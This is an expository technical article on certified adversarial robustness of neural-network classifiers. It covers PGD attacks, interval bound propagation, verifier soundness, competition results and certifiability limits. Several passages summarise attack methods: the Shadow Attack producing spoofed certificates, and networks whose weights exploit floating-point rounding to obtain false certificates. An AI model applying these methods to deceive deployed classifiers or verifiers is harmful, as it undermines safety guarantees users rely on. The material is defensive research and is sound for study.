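# Certified robustness for individual training examples and the role of optimisation convergence

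## Perturbations, margins and provable bounds

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input below a stated size alters the classifier's answer. Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that such proofs exist for the examples in its training set and can be found with little computation. It often leaves some of those examples without a proof. This may be because training or the search for a proof stopped too early, because the proof method is too crude for that network, or because the network misclassifies a nearby input.

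The subject began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the name "adversarial examples" for inputs that a network misclassifies after an imperceptible, non-random change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the change as small but intentionally worst-case.

"Small" needs a number and a way of measuring. Write δ for the change to an input x. The two usual measures are

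$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The perturbation radius ε is the largest value the chosen norm may take, and the inputs x + δ within that limit form the ball of radius ε around x. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, since each pixel value may move by up to ε independently of the others. At ε = 2/255, each may shift by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, so a big change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Radii in the two norms are not interchangeable. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so a corner of its ℓ∞ box lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 55ε from the image.

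Now let y be the correct class and f_j(x) the network's score for class j. The margin is

$$m(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y} f_j(x),$$

which is positive exactly when the network answers y. The network is robust at x if the margin stays positive over the whole ball. A certificate is a proof that it does, and a counterexample is a specific input in the ball where it does not. For every example exactly one of the two exists, and the difficulty is finding out which. An example is uncertified when nobody has produced a certificate for it, whether or not the network is in fact robust there. Since a larger ball contains every smaller one, a certificate at ε also covers all smaller radii.

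### What a verifier may answer

A verifier is a program that searches for certificates. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check (for example, one image and one ε) and a timeout. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

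That penalty discourages unsoundness. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an example that has a counterexample. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that always answers "unknown" is also sound. When a sound verifier fails to certify an example, the example's robustness is unknown, as Li (2023) points out in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*.

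Completeness, the counterpart to soundness, is defined in two ways. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a method complete if it returns "true" for every robust input. An attack that declares an input robust whenever it finds no error is complete in this sense, but unsound. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a complete verifier, given unlimited time, always returns either a certificate or a counterexample. The stricter definition is the one that matters for uncertified examples.

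Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition's organisers still tightened their checks in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small numerical tolerance. Enlarging the input region even slightly can create a counterexample where none existed. Rounding can also undermine certificates, because verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while computers use finite precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

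### Searching for errors: projected gradient descent

An attack is a search for a counterexample. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in the ball and moves every coordinate by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the network's loss. It then pulls the result back into the ball and repeats. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

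$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, α the step size and Π the projection back into the ball. (For an ℓ∞ ball the projection just clips each coordinate.)

A successful PGD attack proves that a network is not robust at the example attacked, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small network, a handwritten eight and ε = 0.1. After 200 PGD iterations with 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image PGD had found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

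Running PGD for longer does not always help. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) noticed that on robust images the attack often cycles between the same few points on the surface of the ball. Detecting the cycle lets them stop early without changing the result. A cycle proves only that this run will never succeed, and the rest of the ball may still contain errors. The number of iterations needed also varies between images. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier at ε = 4/255, the median attack needed three iterations, while some images need thousands.

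An attack can miss errors, but every error it finds is real, so the model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A stronger attack lowers that bound.

### Bounding from the other side: intervals

A relaxation can underestimate robustness but not overestimate it. It replaces the set of outputs the network can reach with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the margin is positive everywhere in the larger set, it is positive for every output the network can reach. If the margin is not positive at some point in the larger set, the example may still be robust, because the network may be unable to produce that output.

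The simplest relaxation in wide use is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. For an ℓ∞ ball it starts from x − ε and x + ε in every coordinate. A linear layer with weights W and biases b acts on the interval's centre c and half-width r:

$$c=\frac{u+l}{2},\quad r=\frac{u-l}{2},\qquad c'=Wc+b,\quad r'=|W|\,r,\qquad [l',u']=[c'-r',\,c'+r'].$$

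The absolute value is there because a negative weight flips an interval without shrinking it. The usual nonlinearity, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), never decreases as z grows, so its limits are just

$$l'=\max(0,l),\qquad u'=\max(0,u).$$

Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole computation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. They also get a tighter bound by folding the margin into the last linear layer, which subtracts the scores before bounding them. Suppose two classes have scores h + 1 and h, with h in [0, 2]. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least 1 − 2 = −1, while subtracting first gives exactly 1.

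IBP bounds are sometimes exact. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU in [0, 2] and the output in [0, 2], and the input (1, 1) attains the lower bound of 0. IBP is exact here because no neuron appears twice in the network.

Repetition spoils this. Take one input x, two separate hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and the margin

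$$m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.6.$$

It is a silly network, with a true margin of 0.6 everywhere. Put the centre at x = 0 and set ε = 1. Each hidden neuron receives a value in [−1, 1] and outputs something in [0, 1]. The last layer adds the first neuron and subtracts the second, so the interval for the margin has centre 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.6 and half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The lower limit is

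$$0-1+0.6=-0.4,$$

and a perfectly robust point goes uncertified. To reach −0.4 the first neuron would have to output 0 while the second outputs 1, and no x does that. This is the general pattern: IBP bounds each neuron independently, so its final bound usually matches no actual perturbation, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, observe. The radius matters as well. At radius ε the IBP lower limit for this network is 0.6 − ε, so the same point does get its certificate at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1 it takes more work on the unchanged network, by optimising the bound or splitting the input range, to rescue it.

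### Training against a worst case

Mądry and colleagues pose robust training as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the loss on each example under its worst perturbation, and the outer minimisation chooses weights that keep this loss low. Adversarial training uses the perturbation found by PGD, so it underestimates the inner maximum. Certified training overestimates it by using a relaxation to prove a lower bound on the margin. The loss at that bound, called the certified loss, is at least as large as the true worst-case loss. In IBP training with many classes, the certified loss is computed by giving the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest.

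With two classes and the logistic loss, the certified loss is log(1 + e^(−m̲)), where m̲ is the lower bound on the margin. The toy network above has a true worst-case loss of log(1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.44, but IBP's bound of −0.4 gives a certified loss of about 0.91. A certificate requires a value below log 2 ≈ 0.69, so training on the certified loss would keep changing the weights to correct an error the network does not make. These changes can still help, because Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained this way adapt until the crude bound becomes fairly tight.

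Many recent methods train on a loss that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, for example, uses a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

Training and verification can each stop before converging. Training convergence means that the training loss approaches a minimum as the weights change. Wang and colleagues prove this for IBP training under restrictive conditions. Verifier convergence means that the bound or search for one input approaches its final answer while the weights stay fixed.

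### Robust accuracy between two limits

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed examples that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a stated radius. A sound verifier certifies only robust examples, and a robust example survives every attack, so on any one set of examples

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}\ \le\ \text{standard accuracy}.$$

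Mao and colleagues measured everything except the true value for networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 they found, in per cent:

| Training method | Certified | Under attack | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99 | 56.10 | 67.49 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 67.69 | 78.82 |
| PGD (adversarial training) | about 0 | 72.41 | 88.67 |

The two limits determine the IBP network's true robust accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. For MTL-IBP, they are 3.28 points apart. The "about 0" in the PGD row comes from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds each. These measurements cannot show whether the PGD network is robust on most of the 72.41% of images where the attack failed, or on far fewer.

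Stronger attacks or tighter verified bounds can narrow the gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) attributes part of the gap to weak attacks. Correcting for three ways in which PGD overstates robustness changed accuracy under attack by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points on provably trained networks. In one CIFAR-10 case, the correction brought it within 0.46 points of the verified lower bound.

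A related quantity is coverage, the share of a stated set of examples that receive a certificate at a given radius and computing budget. Coverage depends on which set is chosen. For the MTL-IBP network, it is 64.41/78.82, or about 82%, among the images the network classifies correctly.

### Why exact answers can take so long

With unlimited time, a complete verifier would close the gap. In a ReLU network, it could do this by minimising the margin for every combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear, and minimising the margin becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which is too many to try every combination. Their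 solver succeeded because many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter for the property being verified.

No known method avoids the blow-up in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof. Certification is the complement of this problem. An algorithm that always answered in time polynomial in the network's size would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

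Soltanalian's version of the argument is easy to follow. Take a logical formula made of m clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". Give every variable one input coordinate in [0, 1] and every clause four ReLUs, wired so that the network's highest output is

$$\frac{m-u^*}{3},$$

where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any true/false assignment leaves unsatisfied. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 offer no way to cheat, because rounding each coordinate to the nearer end never lowers the output. So whoever can tell whether the output ever reaches m/3 can tell whether the formula has a solution, and that is a classic NP-complete problem.

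Soltanalian shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network of this kind, even with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ added to every weight and bias. The worst-case hardness therefore does not depend on exact weights. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide.

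A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer splits its input space into at most roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. This bound grows exponentially with d, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that no general verification method can be much faster than checking the pieces one by one, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds (roughly, that satisfiability problems like the one above need exponential time).

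These are worst-case results, and none shows that the networks people train are usually hard to verify. They do mean that a complete verifier needs a time limit in practice, and that some examples may reach that limit with neither a certificate nor a counterexample. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image and then used a linear relaxation. They counted every image still undecided as attackable, so their published error rates may overstate the true ones.

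## What a certificate guarantees for a training example and for a new input

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) gives one guarantee for training examples, which come with their correct labels, and another for inputs that a deployed network must classify without a label.

Both guarantees use the same calculation. Pick a class c. Their method computes a number B(x, c) that is never larger than the smallest lead c has over any other class anywhere in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. (The number comes from a relaxation, so it may be too low.) When the correct label y is known, the guarantee is

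$$B(x,y)\ge 0\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{no input within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ gets a class other than } y.$$

A bound of exactly zero allows a tie between two classes, which a strict inequality would exclude. Wong and Kolter call the share of examples without this certificate the robust error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy.

For a new input nobody knows y, so the network's own prediction ŷ takes its place:

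$$B(x,\hat y)\ge 0\ \Longrightarrow\ x \text{ is not a perturbed version of a correctly classified input.}$$

More exactly, if the network's prediction ŷ for x is certified at radius ε, there is no genuine example x\* within ε of x that the network classifies correctly while misclassifying x. If an attack produced x by changing x\* by at most ε, then x\* lies in the ball around x that the certificate covers, so the network also gives x\* the class ŷ. If ŷ is correct for x\*, it is also correct for x and the attack has failed, as long as such a small change does not alter what the picture shows.

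This lets the certificate serve as a detector that flags every incoming input for which the calculation gives no certificate. Wong and Kolter point out that the detector has no false negatives, though it also flags some harmless inputs. For example, suppose a one-dimensional classifier answers A below 0 and B from 0 upwards, with ε = 0.1. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified A has to reach 0 but cannot get as far as 0.1. Every successful attack in that direction therefore ends in the strip between 0 and 0.1, where no input gets a certificate because the ball around it reaches back into A. A genuine B at 0.05 lies in the same strip, so the detector flags it too. A looser bound widens the strip, causing more false alarms but still no missed attacks.

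### Why certified training examples prove nothing about new ones

Each training certificate covers one ball, so certifying the whole training set covers only those balls. Wong and Kolter illustrate this in two dimensions. They drew 12 random points in the unit square, at least 0.16 apart in ℓ∞ distance so that balls of radius 0.08 would not overlap. They labelled the points at random and trained a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. Ordinary training left counterexamples inside some of the balls, while certified training reached zero robust error, so all 12 points had certificates.

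Because the labels were random, a thirteenth point has no correct label. Wong and Kolter state that the example has "no notion of generalization" and shows only that the method can fit a function robustly. The 12 boxes have a combined area of at most 12 × 0.16² ≈ 0.31, so the certificates do not constrain the network on at least 69% of the square.

With images, the covered share is far smaller. At ε = 2/255, the balls around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fill less than one part in 10⁵⁵³⁸ of the space of possible inputs. This fraction exaggerates the problem because photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. Still, apart from near-duplicates, a new photograph will hardly ever be within two brightness steps of a training image in all 3,072 pixel values.

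The link between training certificates and new inputs is therefore statistical. Researchers estimate how often new images from the same source will get a certificate by computing certificates on images the network never trained on. Proving robustness for a particular new image requires a new calculation. That calculation works on any ReLU network, however it was trained, but Wong and Kolter found that the bounds were by far the tightest on networks trained to minimise the certified loss.

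### Certified and wrong

A predicted label can have a valid certificate and still be wrong. Suppose that in the one-dimensional case the true boundary between A and B is at 0.5, so that an input at 0.3 is an A. If the network labels it B, that label still has a valid certificate, because the network's own boundary is 0.3 away from the input.

Figures from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, show how common this can be. The certifier there uses ℓ2 balls and a Lipschitz constant L for each pair of classes, meaning that the lead of one class over the other changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. It issues a certificate when the predicted class leads every other class by more than L·ε. Subtracting the examples that are both certified and correct from all certified examples gives the last column (all figures are percentages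 of the test set, before any allowance for rounding):

| Data set | Correct | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.40 | 95.74 | 95.40 | 0.34 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.10 | 83.65 | 79.54 | 4.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74 | 46.12 | 35.95 | 10.17 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 71.91 | 82.88 | 62.69 | 20.19 |

HIGGS is a two-class task with 28 measurements per example. About a fifth of its 500,000 test points have a certificate for the wrong class, and these make up 72% of the network's errors. About 76% of certified predictions are right, only slightly more than the 72% for all predictions. The difference is larger on CIFAR-10, where 78% of certified predictions are right, compared with 58% of all predictions. Wong and Kolter noticed a similar pattern on MNIST, where misclassified digits tended to lie closer to the decision boundary.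 How well a certificate predicts correctness therefore depends on the data, because the proof itself is not evidence that the predicted class is right.

Those errors occurred without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced the "Shadow Attack", which lets the norm of the change grow well beyond ε. To keep the change inconspicuous, the attack penalises changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, shift the average colour, or differ across the red, green and blue channels. This leaves mostly smooth lightening and darkening. Under these penalties, the attack searches for an image that the model misclassifies and that lies far from the decision boundary.

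The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with a tighter relaxation. It reuses the loss term that rewards tight bounds during training to get a certificate for a wrong class. At ε = 8/255, nine small networks gave a certified correct label to an average of 27.9% of unmodified images and a certified wrong label to an average of 33.1% of attack images. For eight larger networks, the averages were 28.8% and 32.7%.

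Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a certified ℓ2 radius from how consistently those copies receive the same label. On CIFAR-10, the attack images had larger average radii than natural images at all four noise levels. The result was weaker on ImageNet, where the averages were nearly equal at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30) and the attack images had a smaller average radius at the highest (0.64 against 1.04).

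They call these certificates "spoofed" but acknowledge that the certificates are technically correct, because the network does give one class to the whole ball around the attack image. The original image lies outside that ball, so the guarantee for predicted labels does not apply to it.

### Are norm-ball certificates worth having?

Critics mainly object that users will misread what a certificate means. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) warns that presenting certification as robustness to adversarial examples can create a false sense of security, because adversarial examples can have certificates too. Certificates may even help an attacker, since a certified radius gives a minimum distance to the nearest decision boundary. The paper's certificate-exploiting attack produced norm-minimising adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more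 than 10%.

A second objection is that norm balls are a poor model of the changes people consider harmless. A picture of one-pixel black and white stripes looks the same when shifted sideways by one pixel, but every pixel changes by the full brightness range, 255/255. A typical certificate covers changes of only 2/255 or 8/255. Wong and Kolter raised this objection themselves. They cited specially made glasses that defeated face recognition, and simple rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers, as attacks outside any small ℓ∞ ball.

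Advocates of certificates point out that researchers repeatedly broke other published defences. At one leading machine-learning conference, many of the defences were broken before the review period had ended. A certificate guarantees that no change inside its ball will alter the network's answer, even if the attacker knows every weight or uses a method nobody has invented yet. Robustness inside the ball is also a reasonable minimum, because a network that changes its answer after an invisible change to the pixels fails any broader standard that includes such changes.

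When inputs are sensor readings, a box around the measured values is often a natural way to describe the uncertainty. One set of VNN-COMP problems, from Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. In its robustness properties, between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.

Verifiers can also handle other sets of changes if someone can specify them. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark that allows tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, instead of letting the pixels change freely. In another benchmark, the set is the smallest box that contains the numerical representations of machine-generated rewordings of a sentence. A rewording that the generator did not produce can fall outside the box.

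The critics are right that a certificate is a bad test of whether a label is correct, and the HIGGS figures show this without any attack. The guarantee inside the ball still holds. A training example comes with its label, so a certificate for that label also rules out a certified but wrong prediction. The second objection still applies to training examples, because the stripes can move in a training picture too.

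### Real numbers and rounded ones

Wong and Kolter's guarantees, like those of most verifiers, ignore rounding in the deployed network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this omission can produce false certificates, and found examples for two verifiers. They searched for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error can change the answer.

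Both were complete verifiers, which don't underestimate robustness and so leave no margin for rounding error. Murray asked whether a less precise certifier, which does underestimate robustness, leaves enough. The certifier tested, by Tobler and colleagues, computes in exact fractions, and its code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It does issue false certificates, but for ordinarily trained networks in single precision, Murray found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a PGD search around every certified test image found no false certificates.

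Murray then altered the weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect again in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but neighbouring single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the scores. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly (against 98.40% before), and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit image that was within the radius but classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

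Murray's remedy is to demand a larger lead,

$$m(x)>L\varepsilon+E,$$

where E bounds how much rounding can change the lead, both at x and anywhere else in the ball. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. The extra term costs little on most data sets. On MNIST the certified share falls from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 46.12% to 18.90%, and measuring the network's actual rounding errors with a higher-precision run brings it back up to 32.95%. More training steps aimed at the real-number margin would not address this loss directly, since it comes from the allowance for rounding. In double precision the loss disappears, and in half precision the method certifies nothing.

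The order of operations can change unintentionally. Szász and colleagues ran one of their manipulated networks on the same graphics processor with two batch sizes. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. All ten verifier configurations they tried detected that manipulation but missed two others. They conclude that a verifier can be sound for a deployed network if it is given the exact order and rounding of the operations, and that without such assumptions verification probably requires too much computation.

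Murray's search found no false certificates at ordinary radii, which is fairly reassuring for someone certifying their own network at those radii. It is much less reassuring for a network from an untrusted source, because somebody may have chosen its weights to exploit the rounding.

The same mismatch complicates the counterexample checks that VNN-COMP tightened in 2026. The organisers now allow no tolerance on the input and run the network on it with one fixed version of one program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any tool that answered "verified". If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that answered "verified". Ladner and colleagues admit this is a compromise. For inputs very close to the boundary,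 the verdict still depends on details of the arithmetic, so one tool may have a valid proof about real numbers while another has an input that violates the property when a computer runs the network on it.

### Bugs and checkable proofs

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error. Such errors are hard to notice on difficult problems, because a false certificate is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported verifying every instance in a set of image-transformer problems. No tool had a counterexample to any of them, but the claim later turned out to be unsound.

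In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems with known answers. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen points near the surface of each ball, while adversarial training made the networks robust almost everywhere else. They ran strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks missed. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, so an attack had only a very small region to find.

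Three established verifiers failed the test. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly certified all nine instances in one of their two modes. Both relied on the same software library, which handled one type of layer incorrectly until its developers fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 90% to 100% of the planted instances on three other networks, for reasons that remain unclear.

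VNN-COMP has since adopted the idea. In the 2025 version, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance had a counterexample, so any "verified" answer probably meant a bug. The 2026 version has planted counterexamples in only some of its 60 instances, so a tool's developers can't know all the answers beforehand. Another benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, half of them with a solution and half without, so the correct verdicts are also known.

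In the 2026 results for the main set of benchmarks, Agate had 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Because these totals include missing counterexamples, they don't measure how many certificates were false. Agate's developer reported that a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples had made them invalid. α,β-CROWN, which had one error, produced 1,982 certificates and 1,182 counterexamples.

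A low count of incorrect results does not show that a tool is sound, either. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, so its "verified" answers are not proofs, as its developer acknowledges. It received credit for 204 such answers and had two incorrect results of any kind. Most of its unproved answers may well be true, and the competition can penalise a false one only if another tool refutes it or the correct verdict is known beforehand.

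Counterexamples are easy to check, and verifiers could make certificates checkable too by writing out the proof for a separate, much simpler program to examine. For the toy network from earlier, the margin is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.6 for x between −1 and 1, and a full proof has two cases. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, and if x ≥ 0, both output x, so the margin is 0.6 in either case. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the interval and that the arithmetic is right, so the check is valid even if the program that found the split has bugs. For a large network, the proof may have a huge number of cases, and the checker has to go through them all.

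Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each proof method works with only one verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "verified" answers as a long-term goal for the competition. Proofs may become more important as developers write verifiers with AI. Vibecheck, built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026 with no incorrect results on record.

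A machine-checked proof covers only the statement it proves. Tobler and colleagues' certifier had such a proof but issued false certificates, because its theorem was about real numbers and the network ran in single precision. Murray's theorems cover rounding, and a proof assistant has checked them, but the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that apply them have no such proof. Murray confirmed that the real-arithmetic part of that code exactly reproduced the output of Tobler and colleagues' certifier on three image networks, and relied on a careful audit for the rest.

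## Whether every training example can be certified at once

Better optimisation can produce some of the missing certificates, but no network can produce others. Every training example can be certified at the same radius only if three conditions hold: examples with different labels lie far enough apart, some network has bounds tight enough to prove robustness at every example, and the architecture in use is large enough to represent such a network.

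### Examples that are too close together

Suppose two training images with different labels are an ℓ∞ distance D apart. The image halfway between them is D/2 from each, so at any ε ≥ D/2 it lies in the ε-balls around both. Certifying both images would prove that the network gives the halfway image two different labels, which is impossible. At least one of the two images therefore can't be certified at that ε, whatever the network, the verifier or the training time.

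Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured D for four image collections by finding each training image's nearest neighbour with a different label. Half of D is the limit that ε must stay below:

| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest D | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (about 8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
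| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual radii are all below the limit, and so is the larger radius of 0.3 common for MNIST. But the SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, has three such pairs and two noisy images. No network can give one image two labels, so at least one copy in each pair cannot be certified even at ε = 0. So not every training example in these two datasets can be certified, but the data rule out only a handful.

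Separation is also enough for a robust classifier to exist. One such classifier gives each input the label of its nearest training image. An input less than D/2 from a training image x is more than D/2 from every image with a different label, so it gets x's label. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for whole distributions and conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict. Earlier work described a distribution on which every accurate classifier is fragile, and they reply that its classes overlap. They concede that the distance between the underlying classes cannot be determined from a sample. That uncertainty affects new images, but the distances between images in a finite training set can be measured directly.

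### Three points on a line

The nearest-neighbour rule is not a neural network, and it does not give a network a proof of robustness that takes little computation. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows what the second premise adds, using a data set of three points, −2, 0 and 2, labelled −, + and −. A network classifies an input by the sign of its single output f(x).

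Here D = 2. At ε = 1 the balls [−1, 1] and [1, 3] share the point 1, where f would have to be both positive and negative, so that radius is infeasible. At ε = 0.6 the balls are well apart. Try the network

$$f_1(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which is just 1 − |x|. It is robust at all three points for every ε below 1. But on the middle ball, [−0.6, 0.6], IBP lets each ReLU take any value in [0, 0.6] independently, so its lower limit is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The true minimum is 0.4, and the middle point goes uncertified. Now change the weights:

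$$f_2(x)=1-2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.6)-2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.6).$$

On the middle ball, both ReLUs output exactly 0, so IBP returns exactly 1. On the right-hand ball, [1.4, 2.6], the first ReLU lies in [0.8, 2] and the second is 0, so the output lies in [−4, −1]. The left-hand ball gives the same output bounds by symmetry. All three points therefore have certificates at ε = 0.6 under f₂, even though it assigns each input the same class as f₁ does. An optimiser could in principle have obtained the certificate missing under f₁ by changing the weights, but no optimiser can make all three points certifiable at ε = 1.

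The second network is also limited, because IBP certifies its middle point only for ε below 0.8. Replacing 0.6 by a larger threshold t, and 2.5 by 1/(1 − t), raises that limit to (1 + t)/2, which is always below 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can avoid such a limit. A ReLU network that classifies all three points correctly at every radius below 1 must, by continuity, output 0 at both −1 and 1. They show that when a ReLU network has the same output at two points, IBP's bounds include that output for some interval strictly between them. So for every radius below 1 some network has all three certificates, but no single network has them at all such radii.

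### Existence theorems and impossibility theorems

The trick in f₂ also works for images. For each training image xᵢ, with pixel values xᵢₖ, build a "bump" that is 1 on the image's ball and 0 on the ball of any image with a different label:

$$\varphi_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{D-2\varepsilon}\sum_k\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k-x_{ik}-\varepsilon)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{ik}-\varepsilon-x_k)\big]\Big).$$

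On xᵢ's own ball, every inner ReLU outputs 0 and IBP gives exactly 1. The ball of a differently labelled image is at least D − 2ε away in at least one pixel value, so the sum is at least D − 2ε and IBP gives exactly 0. If each class's score is the sum of the bumps for its training images, every training image has an IBP margin of at least 1 at any chosen ε below D/2.

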